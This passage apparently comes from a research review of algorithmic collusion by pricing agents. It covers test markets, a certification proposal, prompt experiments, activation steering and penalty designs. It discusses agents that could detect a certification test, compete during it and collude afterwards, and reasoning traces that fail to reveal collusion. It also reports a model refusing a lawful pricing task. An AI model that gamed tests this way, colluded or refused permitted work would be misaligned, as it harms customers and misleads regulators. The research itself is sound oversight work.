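The *Science* article calls for the kind of research programme that Harrington had outlined. Lawmakers could then ban the collusive rules that the research identified. The article cites as a precedent *U.S. v. Michael Coscia*, a 2017 case that made certain programmed trading rules illegal. Alternatively, lawmakers could hold firms responsible for whatever rules their algorithms learn, which would give firms a reason to monitor them. The article contains no scheme for approving algorithms before use, although Gal counts it among proposals for such approval.

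Calvano and colleagues also hoped that algorithms might one day explain their strategies in words, because algorithms could collude in ways no economist has imagined. Language models already write out their reasoning, but *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) and Lee and Park's *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) both report that this reasoning is a poor guide to whether the models' prices are collusive.

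### Studying collusion in a test market

Ezrachi and Stucke propose that competition agencies build a "collusion incubator". An agency would examine the pricing algorithms used in a market and run its own versions alongside them until its versions responded the same way. It would then change one condition at a time, for example by adding a seller, merging two sellers or slowing price changes, to see what makes collusion more or less stable.

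An agency could test a pricing rule on simulated sellers before imposing it on real ones, which could be useful for rules that delay price changes. Austria and Western Australia limit how often petrol stations can match each other's prices, so that a discounter keeps its advantage for longer. A government could go further and allow price cuts at once but delay increases. Ezrachi and Stucke point out that this might backfire. A large seller could punish a discounter by undercutting it, and the discounter, unable to raise its price quickly, might have to cut further. If the discounter's software predicted this, it might never offer the discount.

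Assad and colleagues describe an experiment of this type by Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, who simulated an online marketplace with Q-learning sellers. Under one rule, the marketplace showed shoppers only the products with the lowest prices. Theory predicted that colluding sellers would barely lower their prices, so shoppers would lose more from the smaller choice than they gained from lower prices. With patient sellers, this happened in some simulations, but when the products were similar, prices fell enough to leave shoppers better off. A second rule also gave sellers that cut their prices an advantage in later periods, and it lowered prices substantially under a wide range of conditions.

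Ezrachi and Stucke acknowledge that an incubator is relatively static and will miss long-term changes in the market and in the algorithms. This limitation matters more when deciding whether a particular firm may use a particular agent than when comparing market rules.

### A worked example of a test

An examiner might test a single agent in the standard simulated market. The examiner knows that market's costs and demand formula, so they can calculate the competitive price exactly, which is rarely possible in a real market.

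1. Run two copies of the agent against each other, starting near the competitive price of 1.473, until their prices settle.
2. Calculate the price index and the profit gain.
3. Force one copy to cut its price for a single period, then let it choose freely again and record both prices until they settle.
4. Do the same with a forced price rise.
5. Repeat the test from fresh starts and against other opponents.

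If the two copies settle at a price of 1.78, as the Q-learners typically did, the price index is 0.68 and the profit gain is 0.87. An agent that took its rival's price of 1.78 as given would have charged about 1.61, so whatever the reason, these agents are not competing.

Forcing one copy of the algorithm to cut its price helps show why the agents set the prices they do. If one copy drops its price to 1.66, an agent that takes that price as given will lower its own from 1.61 to 1.55, then raise it again as soon as the rival does. The Q-learners instead dropped to about 1.54 and took several periods to recover. A small cut distinguishes the two kinds of agent better than a large one, because a competitive agent responds less to a smaller cut, while the Q-learners' response did not shrink.

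The examiner can also calculate whether the response is severe enough to deter undercutting. A firm that cuts its price from 1.78 to 1.61 raises its profit for that period from 0.323 to 0.355, a gain of 0.032. If the rival then charges 1.54, the firm can earn at most 0.252, which is 0.071 less than before the cut. At a discount factor of 0.95, the firm loses about twice as much from one period of punishment as it gained from the cut.

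### The certification proposal

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes a compulsory test of this kind for language models that reason step by step. Regulators would assume that such agents collude, and a firm would have to show otherwise before letting one make market decisions. The paper cites experiments in which agents told only to maximize profit reached prices above the competitive level, and instructions and fines did not reliably restore competition. It sets out four principles for certification but leaves the full design to others.

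One safeguard is to keep the test markets off the public internet and replace them often, so that developers cannot tune their models to pass. The standard market would be a bad choice because its benchmark prices appear in many published papers. An examiner could disguise it a little by multiplying all costs and prices by 3.2, which moves the competitive price to 4.71 and the joint-monopoly price to 6.16 without changing the economics. However, secrecy conflicts with Harrington's view that the law cannot deter managers unless they can tell when they are breaking it. A regulator could address both concerns by publishing the measure and the pass mark but not the test markets.

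Examiners would score agents by their prices and profits and disregard what the agent or its owner says about its intentions. Profits alone can fail to reveal high prices. If both agents in the standard market charged 2.35, far above even the joint-monopoly price, each would earn 0.223, the same as at the competitive price. Their profit gain would be zero even though customers paid 60 percent more. The paper therefore also requires prices close to the competitive level.

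The agent would face varied opponents, including copies of itself and agents known to compete or collude. Some opponents reveal much more than others. The table compares an agent that takes its rival's price as given with a patient agent (discount factor 0.95) that also considers how the rival will react.

| Opponent | Agent that takes the rival's price as given | Patient agent that considers reactions |
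|---|---|---|
| Always charges 1.473 | 1.473 | 1.473 |
| Always charges 1.925 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| Charges 1.925 until undercut, then 1.473 | 1.66, then 1.473 | 1.925 |
| A copy of itself | 1.473 in the end | anything from 1.473 to 1.925 |

Testing against an opponent with a fixed price cannot distinguish the two agents, because that opponent never reacts. Testing against the opponent that punishes undercutting can, but it also gives false passes. Most of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's Q-learners undercut a scripted opponent of this type, although they kept prices high with their usual partners. An agent should therefore have to pass against every opponent, since an average score could hide a failure.

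The certificate would apply only to a fixed prompt template. Adding instructions, training the model further or altering its internal activity would void the certificate. Regulators would have to choose between narrow certificates, each covering one product, prompt, price range and region, and broad ones that cover a model in many uses. Narrow certificates are easier to defend, but a shop with thousands of products could need many of them.

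The paper does not set a pass mark. A price index of 0.1 corresponds to a price of 1.518 and a profit gain of 0.16, so the regulator must specify which measure the pass mark uses. It must also let agents choose from closely spaced prices, because a coarse price list can by itself raise the profit gain enough to fail a competitive agent.

Test results also vary by chance. In the paper's baseline experiment, 20 runs of 300 periods gave an average profit gain of 0.44, with a margin of error of 0.14. Narrowing the margin to 0.05 would take about 150 runs, or 90,000 pricing decisions by the two agents, for one market and one opponent. That is feasible for software and requires far less data than the trillions of sales an audit might need.

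### The objection that simulations are unrealistic

Simulated markets leave out much of what makes collusion difficult in practice, such as uncertain demand, unequal costs, changing competitors and firms' concern for their reputations. Repeatedly telling agents to maximize profit in a small, closed market may also encourage them to think in terms of rewards and punishments. On this view, the agents are exploiting the structure of the test, and their behaviour is weak evidence of how they would act in real markets.

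The position paper replies that the same criticism applies to every simulation. In a real market, nobody knows the demand formula, so nobody can measure the profit gain. Rejecting all simplifying assumptions would mean giving up on market oversight. The paper also argues that simple test markets probably understate the danger, because real markets have features that help firms coordinate, such as predictable seasons, lasting demand patterns and a stable set of competitors. In the paper's own test, adding noise to the market did not reduce collusion and may have increased it.

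The first reply overstates the choice. Researchers estimated the effect of pricing software on German petrol margins without simulation, and the regret audit uses real sales. It is plausible but unproven that simple markets understate collusion. In experiments by Calvano and colleagues, complications of this kind lowered the profit gain but did not eliminate it.

The objection also applies more strongly to a certificate than to a warning. A simulation in which agents collude shows that they can, which is enough to justify concern. But to certify an agent, the examiner has to predict that it will compete in markets the examiner has never simulated.

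### Why an agent may pass and still collude

Even the number of sellers can change an agent's price index when its behaviour stays the same. Lee and Park calculate that adding a third seller to the standard market lowers the competitive price to about 1.37 and raises the joint-monopoly price to about 2.00. An agent that had settled on 1.473 would therefore have a price index of zero with one rival and 0.16 with two.

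Test results also depend on which other agents the algorithm is paired with. Q-learners that have kept prices high with familiar agents charge much less when paired with unfamiliar ones, and they return to collusive prices only if they can keep learning. An examiner who turned off their learning before such a test might well pass them. Assad and colleagues report that a new agent entering a market of experienced colluders adapts to their high prices instead of exploiting them.

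A test has to give the agents time to learn, and it is hard to know how much they need. In a study of German petrol stations, margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted pricing software. A simulator can run through a year of price changes quickly, but an examiner who stopped too early would see only the competitive prices that come before any rise in margins.

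An algorithm can also keep learning after approval. Ezrachi and Stucke point out that even an honest firm may therefore soon be using a different algorithm from the one it submitted. A Q-learner updates its table after every period, so if any further training voided its certificate, the certificate would expire after the first period. The regulator could require the firm to freeze the agent, but the agent would no longer learn about demand. A language model fits the scheme better because its weights can stay fixed while it sets prices. But the record of past prices in its prompt keeps growing, which may change how it prices.

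Ezrachi and Stucke also doubt that agencies have enough experts to examine so many algorithms, and they expect firms to resist disclosing commercial secrets. They suggest instead an industry code of practice for designing algorithms, backed by random inspections. This would make testing cheaper, and an inspector who arrived unannounced could examine the version in use.

A pricing agent might also recognize that it is being tested, compete during certification and collude afterwards, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. The position paper compares this with the 2015 Volkswagen scandal, in which the cars' software reduced emissions when it detected a laboratory test. The paper suggests measuring the model's internal activity to estimate whether it is treating the situation as a test, then altering that activity so that the model behaves as it would in normal use. The examiner would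 need access to the model's internals, which a company that sells only the use of its model may not want to give.

A developer who keeps adjusting an agent until it passes a test may end up with one that competes everywhere or, without intending any deception, one that competes only under test conditions. Both would get the same score. A regulator could look for the difference by comparing the agent's prices in use with those it set in similar simulated markets. Unexpectedly high prices would justify another examination, but they would not show whether the agent had recognized the test, kept learning, or faced different rivals.

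## Instructing or steering an agent not to collude

When an agent that runs on a language model fails a test, the developer's easiest change is to add an instruction not to collude. Experiments with such instructions have had conflicting results. Prices rose in one, fell to the competitive level in another, and fell almost to cost in a third.

### How a language-model pricing agent works

A language model keeps no memory between requests, so the software around it must supply everything it needs each time it sets a price. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, built such agents for the standard simulated market. In every period, each agent receives a new prompt with four parts:

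1. a goal, such as maximizing long-run profit
2. the cost per unit, and a price that no customer would exceed
3. both firms' prices for the last 100 periods, with the agent's own sales and profits
4. two files of notes, for plans and insights, that the model wrote in the previous period

The model records its observations, rewrites both files and sets a price. The simulator then calculates each firm's sales, and the cycle repeats for 300 periods. The agents can communicate only through their prices.

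The researchers first had several models price a product with no competitor. Only OpenAI's GPT-4 reliably found the monopoly price. It did so in all 12 runs of a later test, but in only six of 12 when the researchers erased its notes after each period. Two of the three runs with Anthropic's Claude 2.1 ended within six periods because the model refused to help set prices, although the task was lawful.

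### Two harmless-looking prompts

Fish and colleagues then compared two prompts for GPT-4 agents in the two-firm market. Both prompts made long-run profit the top priority and told the agent to explore many pricing strategies. P1 added that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". P2 allowed risky or aggressive experiments and included the reminder that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Neither prompt mentions collusion, and an ordinary seller might write either one.

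Both prompts led to supracompetitive prices over 21 runs each, but prices under P1 were much higher and in some runs exceeded the joint-monopoly price of 1.925. Prices under P2 averaged 1.689 over the last 50 periods, a price index of 0.48. The hint about lower prices added no new information, since P1 agents also answered yes all 20 times when asked whether undercutting a competitor typically sells more.

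At Harrington's suggestion, the researchers also changed P2 to say that "profit received sooner is always preferred to profit received later". In theory this should weaken collusion, but the average price hardly changed (1.685), and the agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars. Mentioning the future at all may have made the model give it more weight.

The problem persists in newer models. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 agents with P1 charged an average price of 1.79, a price index of 0.70. Their profit gain was only 0.43. Two agents that both charged 1.79 throughout would have had a profit gain of about 0.89, so prices must have varied widely between runs or between firms.

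A prompt that restrains one model may have a different effect on another. When Garra repeated the comparison with DeepSeek-V3.1, P1 led to an average price of 1.730 and P2 to 1.398, which is below the competitive price of 1.473. Prompt wording also affects bidding in auctions. GPT-4 bidders kept 11.5 percent of an item's value as profit when told in the prompt that lower bids mean lower payments, but only 0.6 percent when told that higher bids win more often.

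### Whether notes about price wars raise prices

The agents' plans in the GPT-4 experiment contained 88,419 sentences, of which 239 mentioned a price war. Nearly all of these were about avoiding one, and P1 agents wrote about 60 percent of those. To test whether such sentences affect prices, Fish and colleagues reset each run to an early period, replaced one agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its insights, and recorded the price it set next.

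Across 3,024 such trials, prices averaged 0.039 higher than in the original runs. The increase was 0.058 for P2 agents but only 0.020 for P1 agents, probably because P1 agents were already avoiding price wars. Erasing the insights is unlikely to have raised prices by itself, because prices fell by 0.038 in a second experiment that combined the same erasure with a sentence about undercutting.

Notes about price wars therefore raise prices, but it is unclear by how much over a whole run. The experiment changed one price at a time, early on, and the effect it measured is small compared with the 0.216 by which P2's average price exceeded the competitive price.

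The researchers also found that agents tended to follow their rival's last price, which they interpret as a sign of a reward–punishment scheme. After a rival cut its price by 0.10, a P1 agent's next price was about 0.01 lower, and a P2 agent's about 0.002 lower. This is weak evidence of punishment, because in this market an agent that simply made the best response to its rival's last price would cut its own by about 0.04.

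### Telling an agent not to collude

Asking a model whether it would lead a seller to collude does little to help a careful seller. When Fish and colleagues put this question to GPT-4, the response was that it would not.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, a position paper, tested direct instructions not to collude. Most of its experiments used a small model with 7 billion parameters, trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model. Agents built on this model kept no notes, and their price history began with a round of prices within 0.05 of the competitive price. One prompt gave the agent only the goal of long-run profit, and another added that the agent must "avoid both intentional and tacit collusion with competitors".

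With that addition, the average price rose from 1.669 to 1.900 and the profit gain fell from 0.442 to 0.188. Two agents that both charged a steady 1.900 would have had a profit gain close to 1, so these agents were pricing erratically. Customers were also worse off, and the share who bought nothing rose from 13 to 30 percent. Judging by the paper's margins of error, the price increase is unlikely to be due to chance, but the fall in profit could be due to chance.

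More explanation did not help. Adding Wikipedia's description of a cartel brought the average price to 2.068, and adding a warning about catastrophic fines brought it to 1.957. Dropping the instruction against collusion and instead telling agents that the government was monitoring their behaviour and thoughts worked somewhat better, with an average price of 1.566.

The same instruction had the opposite effect on GPT-5.4. Its average price fell from 1.554 to 1.474, almost exactly the competitive price, and its profit gain fell from 0.202 to zero. Adding the description of a cartel or the warning about fines made no further difference.

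Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found a much larger effect with GPT-5-mini. They used the same demand formula and costs, but gave each agent a discount factor and reminded it of its last stated strategy. A run ended when the agents' prices stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods. Two patient agents (discount factor 0.95) settled at an average price of 2.312, far above the joint-monopoly price. When the prompt also told them to avoid tacit collusion, without explaining how, they settled at 1.044, just above the cost of 1.

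| Study | Agents | Price without the instruction | Price with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position paper | small DeepSeek-based model | 1.669 | 1.900 |
| Position paper | GPT-5.4 | 1.554 | 1.474 |
| Keppo and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | 2.312 | 1.044 |
| Keppo and colleagues | GPT-5-mini, one agent without the rival's past prices | 2.087 | 1.444 |

In Garra's study, a warning that the market was monitored lowered P1's price only part of the way to the competitive level.

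### What could explain the conflict

The choice of model is the only likely explanation that anyone has tested directly. In the position paper, the same instruction had opposite effects on two models in the same market.

Ability probably explains much of the difference, because the small model had trouble with other instructions too. Two agents using it charged an average of 1.839 when told to maximize demand, which calls for the lowest possible price. That was more than they charged when told to maximize profit. With no competitor, the model even earned more profit when told to maximize demand than when told to maximize profit. A model this unreliable is unlikely to follow a subtler instruction about tacit collusion. But GPT-5.4 also differs from the small model in training, so the comparison does not isolate ability. Testing the instruction on several sizes of the same model would isolate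 it better.

Ability does not obviously explain why GPT-5.4 stopped at the competitive price while GPT-5-mini went far below it, and the wording of the instructions may have contributed. GPT-5.4 responded identically to three versions of its instruction, but all three contained the same central sentence. Nobody has tried one study's instruction on the other study's agents. This experiment would be inexpensive and, given the gap between P1 and P2, useful.

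The starting prices also differed. The GPT-5.4 agents started near the competitive price, while Keppo's agents chose their own first prices. A GPT-5.4 agent that responded to the instruction by leaving its price alone would therefore have done just as well. Starting the GPT-5.4 agents at the joint-monopoly price would show whether they can find the competitive price or only stay near it when they start there.

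Another possible explanation is that GPT-5-mini treats competing as undercutting whatever price it sees, so two such agents would push each other down towards cost. Without any instruction about collusion, two GPT-5-mini agents with a discount factor of zero settled at 1.046, which is below the competitive price that such agents should reach and that Keppo and colleagues' DeepSeek-based agents did reach. When one agent could not see its rival's past prices, the instruction not to collude lowered the average only to 1.444. Both results would fit this explanation, but it remains a guess, based on five runs per condition.

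### Why a price below the competitive level is not compliance

Buyers gain when the price falls to 1.044, at least at first. But each firm then earns about 0.022 per period, a tenth of what it would earn at the competitive price, and a firm with rent and wages to pay would probably lose money. If the losses drove one firm out of the market, the other could charge a monopoly price.

Such an agent also breaks the best-response rule. Against a rival charging 1.044, it could have earned about 0.078 by charging 1.33. This gives it a calibrated regret of about 0.057, nearly twice that of an agent colluding at 1.775, so it would fail the audit proposed by Hartline and colleagues.

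Competition law does not require firms to charge less than the competitive price, and no owner would keep an agent that gives up nine tenths of its profit. The owner could fix the problem by deleting one sentence, the instruction not to collude. Keppo and colleagues acknowledge that firms may have no incentive to include the instruction and that regulators may be unable to verify it.

A low average can also hide high prices in some runs. In Garra's study, P2's average price was below the competitive price, but two of its seven runs had prices above it. A price test should therefore apply to every run and set limits above and below the competitive price.

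### Fines and changes to the model's internal activity

The position paper also tested two measures that do not depend on the pricing agent obeying an instruction. In the first, a "warden" fined the firms, instructed to keep prices low while fining as little as possible. With two firms, the fines took about 4 percent of profits, and the average price was 1.641 with the warden and 1.669 without it, a difference well within the margin of error. With three firms, the price was higher with the warden, at 1.629 against 1.551. Since the warden ran on the same small, weak model as the agents, these results are little evidence about fines in general. According to the position paper, *Institutional AI* (2026) achieved larger improvements in a market where firms choose quantities instead of prices, though profits there also stayed above the competitive level.

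The second measure, called activation steering, worked much better. A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers looked for a pattern in these numbers that distinguished collusive from competitive behaviour.

1. They replayed each period of ten earlier runs and simulated ten possible continuations to estimate the profits that would follow.
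2. They selected the 50 periods that led to the most collusive outcomes and the 50 that led to the most competitive ones, measured by profit gain.
3. They averaged the activations from the model's reasoning in each group and subtracted one average from the other.
4. When the agent next set prices, they added or subtracted a multiple of this difference at layer 18 of the model's 28 layers, for each piece of text it generated.

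Subtracting the difference at full strength brought the average price to 1.494 and the profit gain to 0.013. Adding it at the same strength brought them to 1.766 and 0.781. The change was not visible in the written reasoning. Another copy of the model estimated how likely it was that the reasoning came from a colluding agent, and its average estimate was between 32 and 34 percent at every strength.

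The same data also worked on most of the larger Qwen3 models the researchers tried. Steering brought the 32-billion-parameter model's price to 1.486. The 14-billion-parameter model had a profit gain of zero but a price of 1.569, so its customers were still overpaying. This can happen because the method targets low profits, which can result from poor pricing as well as from competition.

Steering is a more promising way to restrain a small model than any instruction tested on it. However, it requires access to the model's internals, and a firm with that access could reverse the sign of the steering to make the agent more collusive than it was originally. The position paper therefore says that any certified adjustment must be difficult to undo.

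### Agents that differ from each other

The instruction experiments changed both agents at once, but in a real market one firm may comply while its rival does not. Keppo and colleagues' main experiments give some idea of what would happen in that case, because they paired agents that differed in one respect. Most of these experiments used a 32-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, with ten runs per pairing.

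In their theory, collusion is harder when one firm cares little about the future or cannot see what its rival charged. Suppose a firm in Harrington's two-price market notices a price cut by its rival with probability ρ, and both firms charge the low price forever once it does. The rival keeps its price high only if its discount factor is at least 1/(1 + ρ). This threshold rises from one half when the firm notices every cut to two thirds when it notices only half of them.

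| Pair of agents | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.801 | 22% |
| Both short-sighted | 1.472 | 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.619 | 10% |
| One without the rival's past prices | 1.576 | 7% |
| Language model and a Q-learner that has stopped learning | 1.506 | 2% |
| Language model and a Q-learner that is still learning | 1.583 | 8% |
| Larger and smaller language model | 1.775 | 21% |

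The pairs with a Q-learner never settled, so their figures use the lower of the two prices in the last period and understate what the average customer paid. Differences in model size hardly mattered, because the smaller model learned to follow the larger one's price. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) also studies markets with different language models.

The result for unequal data gives some support to rules that restrict agents' access to rivals' data, but in that market one agent could still see everything. Keppo and colleagues did not test the case such rules would create, in which neither agent sees the other's past prices.

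They also conclude that adding sellers breaks up collusion. Average prices were 2.000 with three identical agents, 1.632 with four and 1.514 with five, which they report as 36, 11 and 3 percent above the competitive price. But they calculate all three percentages from the competitive price for two sellers, and that price falls to about 1.37 with three sellers, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five. Measured against those benchmarks, prices were 46, 23 and 15 percent above the competitive level. The five agents never settled on a common price, but they still did not compete fully.

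The closest case to a firm complying alone is a short-sighted agent paired with a patient one. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the short-sighted agent charged about 1.60 and its patient rival 1.65. At those prices, the short-sighted agent earns about 0.298 per period and its rival 0.264. Fish and colleagues likewise found that a P2 agent charged less than a P1 rival and earned more. A firm whose agent competes alone can therefore earn more than its rival, but still less than the 0.327 that each of two patient agents would earn by keeping prices high.

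## Penalties and constraints in the agent's objective

An instruction not to collude leaves the agent's goal of long-run profit in place, and the two can conflict. A developer could change the goal itself. A plain pricing agent maximizes discounted profit,

π₀ + δπ₁ + δ²π₂ + …

where πₜ is its profit in period t and δ is the discount factor. Let hₜ stand for the overcharge, some measure of how far the price exceeds the competitive price. There are three ways to alter the objective:

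- A *penalty* replaces each period's profit πₜ with πₜ − λhₜ, where λ is the charge per unit of overcharge.
- A *hard constraint* keeps the objective but removes every price at which hₜ exceeds a limit.
- A *shorter planning horizon* lowers δ. When δ is zero, the agent maximizes π₀ and ignores the rest.

### A cap in the standard market

If the developer limits the price index to 0.2, the highest price allowed in the standard simulated market is 1.473 + 0.2 × (1.925 − 1.473), or about 1.563. With a Q-learner, the developer can delete the higher prices from the agent's list, which leaves four of the 15 prices in the original experiment.

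Two agents that would otherwise collude at 1.775 maximize their joint profit under the cap by both charging 1.563, because that profit rises with their common price up to 1.925. Each then earns 0.259 instead of 0.322, and customers pay 6 percent more than the competitive price instead of 20 percent more. The profit gain at the cap is 0.32, so the firms keep nearly a third of a monopoly's extra profit even if the regulator meant to leave them only a fifth.

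The remaining collusion also becomes easier to sustain. If both firms charge 1.925, a firm that undercuts raises its profit for one period from 0.337 to 0.412. The threat of a permanent return to competitive prices deters this only if the discount factor δ is at least 0.39. At the cap, undercutting raises profit only from 0.259 to 0.262, so the same threat deters it whenever δ is above 0.07, and even very impatient agents could keep their prices at the cap.

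The cap should apply to the agent's own price, not the market average. If the average were capped at 1.563 and a rival charged 1.925, the agent could charge no more than 1.20, although its best response is 1.66. With the same cap on its own price, the agent still could not charge 1.66, but it could charge up to 1.563.

### How a penalty relates to a cap

A penalty can lead to the same price as the constraint. When both firms charge 1.563, raising the price index by another 0.01 would add about 0.0017 to each firm's profit. If the penalty takes 0.0017 for each 0.01 of the index, the firms gain nothing by going higher. At lower prices, a small increase adds more profit than the penalty takes away, so 1.563 is their best price. The matching penalty rate λ, here 0.17 per unit of the index, is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which profit would rise if the developer relaxed the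 limit slightly.

With half that penalty, the firms would settle at a price of about 1.78, which is a price index of 0.69. The right λ also changes with costs and demand. Setting the penalty wrong therefore affects the price, unlike setting a cap wrong, which affects the firm's profit.

Constrained reinforcement learning methods can find λ by trial and error. They raise λ while the agent exceeds the limit and lower it when the agent stays within the limit. The agent may break the limit many times while λ adjusts, which removing the forbidden prices from its list would prevent. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) uses a similar tool, a reward with two objectives for pricing agents, but to study collusion, including the kind in which one firm exploits regularities in its rivals' software to raise everyone's profits.

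### The overcharge that nobody observes

Both the penalty and the cap depend on the competitive price, which nobody can calculate without every firm's costs and a demand formula.

Even small cost changes make a cap fixed at 1.563 too strict or too loose. At a cost of 1.10, the cap equals the competitive price, and at any higher cost it would force agents to charge less than competing firms would. At a cost of 0.90, the competitive price falls to about 1.381, and the same cap allows a price index of 0.35. The developer could link the cap to the firm's reported costs, but the owner would then have a reason to overstate them.

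Calibrated regret could serve as hₜ instead, but it needs a lot of data and becomes very small near the competitive price. When both agents charge 1.563, each has a regret of only 0.003, about a tenth of its regret at 1.775, so a penalty on regret would do little to remove the last part of an overcharge.

### Fixed fines and damages

The form of the penalty matters as much as its size. Harrington (2005), in *Optimal Cartel Pricing in the Presence of an Antitrust Authority*, modelled a human cartel that fears detection. Customers become suspicious when prices change sharply. If the authorities catch the cartel, each firm pays a fixed fine plus damages, which accumulate with the overcharge on every unit sold and fade as old evidence deteriorates. The cartel therefore raises its price gradually, towards a long-run level that maximizes

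π(p) − κ × x(p), with κ = δφγ / [1 − δβ(1 − φ)]

Here x is the overcharge for one period, φ the chance of detection when the price is steady, γ the multiple of damages the firm expects to pay, and β the share of past damages customers can still prove one period later. This has the same form as a penalty in an agent's objective, with κ in place of λ.

The fixed fine does not appear in the formula. Once the price is steady, the chance of paying the fine is the same at every price level, so the fine reduces expected profit equally at every price and the cartel ends up at the joint-monopoly price. A large enough fine can still deter firms from forming a cartel, or slow the price rise. If a high price level also arouses suspicion, fines lower the long-run price somewhat, but the price stays close to the monopoly level as long as detection depends mainly on price changes.

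Damages lower the long-run price by an amount that depends on how the court calculates them. The table shows the formula's results for the standard market, with κ = 1/2.

| Penalty | Price a colluding pair would choose | Price index |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fine | 1.925 | 1 |
| Half the overcharge above 1.473, on units sold | 1.817 | 0.76 |
| Half the overcharge above the cost of 1, on units sold | 1.925 | 1 |
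| Half the overcharge above 1.473, on units customers would have bought at 1.473 | 1.740 | 0.59 |

Measuring the overcharge from cost has no effect on the firm's price, even though it looks stricter, because the overcharge then equals the firm's profit, and a firm that keeps half its profit chooses the same price as one that keeps all of it. Harrington shows more generally that a lower benchmark price makes the cartel charge more, because selling fewer units reduces the damages. This incentive disappears if damages cover the units that customers would have bought at the benchmark price. If damages cover only units sold, κ would have to be about 0.84 to bring the pair's price down to 1.563.

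Harrington's model assumes that the cartel leaves evidence of its meetings and that its members are patient enough not to undercut each other. Pricing agents that collude tacitly leave no such evidence. But the software can subtract a penalty from the agent's objective in every period, without an investigation or conviction.

### Garra's experiment with expected damages

Garra tested a penalty of this kind on DeepSeek-V3.1 agents in the standard market, with 100 customers per period. The agents used Fish and colleagues' two prompts, P1 and P2. After each period, the simulator reported to each firm its profit minus φₜ × Xₜ, where

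Xₜ = 0.9 × Xₜ₋₁ + 0.15 × max(0, pₜ − 1.473) × qₜ

φₜ = 0.02 + 0.8 × max(0, z̄ₜ − 0.2) + 0.5 × (rise in z since the last period)

Xₜ is the firm's accumulated overcharge, pₜ is its price and qₜ is the number of units it sold. z is the price index of the two firms' average price, and z̄ₜ is the average of z over the last 25 periods. The detection probability φₜ cannot exceed 1 and is zero until 25 periods have passed.

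At a steady price, Xₜ settles at 1.5 times the one-period overcharge. If both firms charged the joint-monopoly price, φₜ would be 0.66 and the penalty would take 48 percent of their profit. Each would keep 17.4 per period, less than the 22.3 it would earn at the competitive price.

Garra compared this penalty with two other measures. The first added a warning to the prompt that a regulator was monitoring the market and might intervene or impose penalties. The second added a third seller, not run by a language model, that drew a random price between 1.428 and 1.518 each period. The table shows averages over the last 50 of 300 periods, with seven runs per prompt and treatment.

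| Treatment | P1 price | P1 price index | P1 runs above the competitive price | P2 price | P2 price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 0.569 | 7 of 7 | 1.398 | −0.166 |
| Warning | 1.582 | 0.242 | 6 of 7 | 1.453 | −0.044 |
| Expected damages | 1.508 | 0.080 | 3 of 7 | 1.432 | −0.091 |
| Random third seller | 1.325 | −0.367 | 0 of 7 | 1.290 | −0.571 |

The last row has its own benchmarks because a third seller makes the market more competitive. The competitive price for the two language-model firms falls to about 1.389 and their joint-monopoly price to about 1.563. The gap between these prices is much narrower than in the other rows, so an index of −0.367 means a price less than 5 percent below the competitive one.

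Seven runs are too few to rank the warning and the damages with confidence. Garra's significance tests compare P1 with P2 under each treatment, not the treatments with one another. The runs also differed in ways the averages don't show. In the final periods, the penalty took 4.74 percent of the P1 firms' profit on average. At a steady price of 1.508 it would have taken about 0.2 percent, so in some runs prices must have been much higher or still moving.

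It is also unclear why the damages worked so well. Two firms that fully understood the penalty would do best by colluding at a price of about 1.65, a price index of 0.39. Each would keep 26.9 per period after damages, well above the competitive 22.3. Even at 1.730, where the P1 agents settled without a penalty, each would have kept about 26.0. The agents therefore cut their prices further than the penalty made worthwhile. They saw only their reduced profits, not the penalty formula, and a keyword search of their plans found no clear sign that they had discovered the regulator. Agents that are better at finding profitable prices might settle on higher prices under the same penalty.

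Garra calls the results exploratory because they come from one model and the constants are a reasonable calibration, not the best possible one. Unlike a real regulator, the simulated one also had exact values for both benchmark prices and deducted a small expected penalty in every period, which gives an agent far more feedback than a rare, large fine. Still, the damages brought P1 prices much closer to the competitive level, whereas the fines set by a language-model warden in the position paper on certification barely changed prices.

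### Ignoring future profit

A designer can shorten the agent's planning horizon without measuring the overcharge. An agent with a discount factor of zero ignores the profit it would later lose by undercutting, so it undercuts whenever that raises its current profit. Its rival does the same until both reach the competitive price.

Slightly shortening the agent's horizon does not prevent collusion. In the standard market, the threat of a permanent return to competitive prices can sustain the joint-monopoly price whenever the discount factor δ is at least 0.39, however short the periods are. To rule out that price, an agent that reprices every hour would have to value the next hour's profit at less than 39% of this hour's. No real firm is that impatient, and a δ just below 0.39 would still allow collusion at lower prices.

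Experiments partly support the theory. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) reports that Q-learners weigh immediate gains against later profit much as the theory of collusion predicts. In the original experiment, the profit gain fell as the agents became less patient, but rose slightly once δ dropped below 0.35. This is probably because δ also affects how fast a Q-learner updates its estimates.

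An agent's prices also depend on how it learns. In *Artificial Intelligence and Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes studied agents that gave no weight to future profit, and found that those that learned only from the prices they had charged could still end up close to the monopoly price. In a reply, *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine and Spurious*, Calvano and colleagues attributed the difference from earlier work to how the agents explore, and argued that agents that explore at random do learn genuine collusion. Even if they are right about those agents, ignoring future profit does not guarantee competitive prices for every kind of learner.

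Other high prices do not depend on planning. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) describes a model in which firms try random prices for a while, estimate demand as if they were monopolists, and then charge the price that looks most profitable. Their prices can end up above the competitive level even though the firms never consider the future. If Lopes de Moraes and De Losso are right that Q-learners keep prices high because they have not discovered that undercutting is profitable, removing the prospect of punishment would not by itself lead them to discover it.

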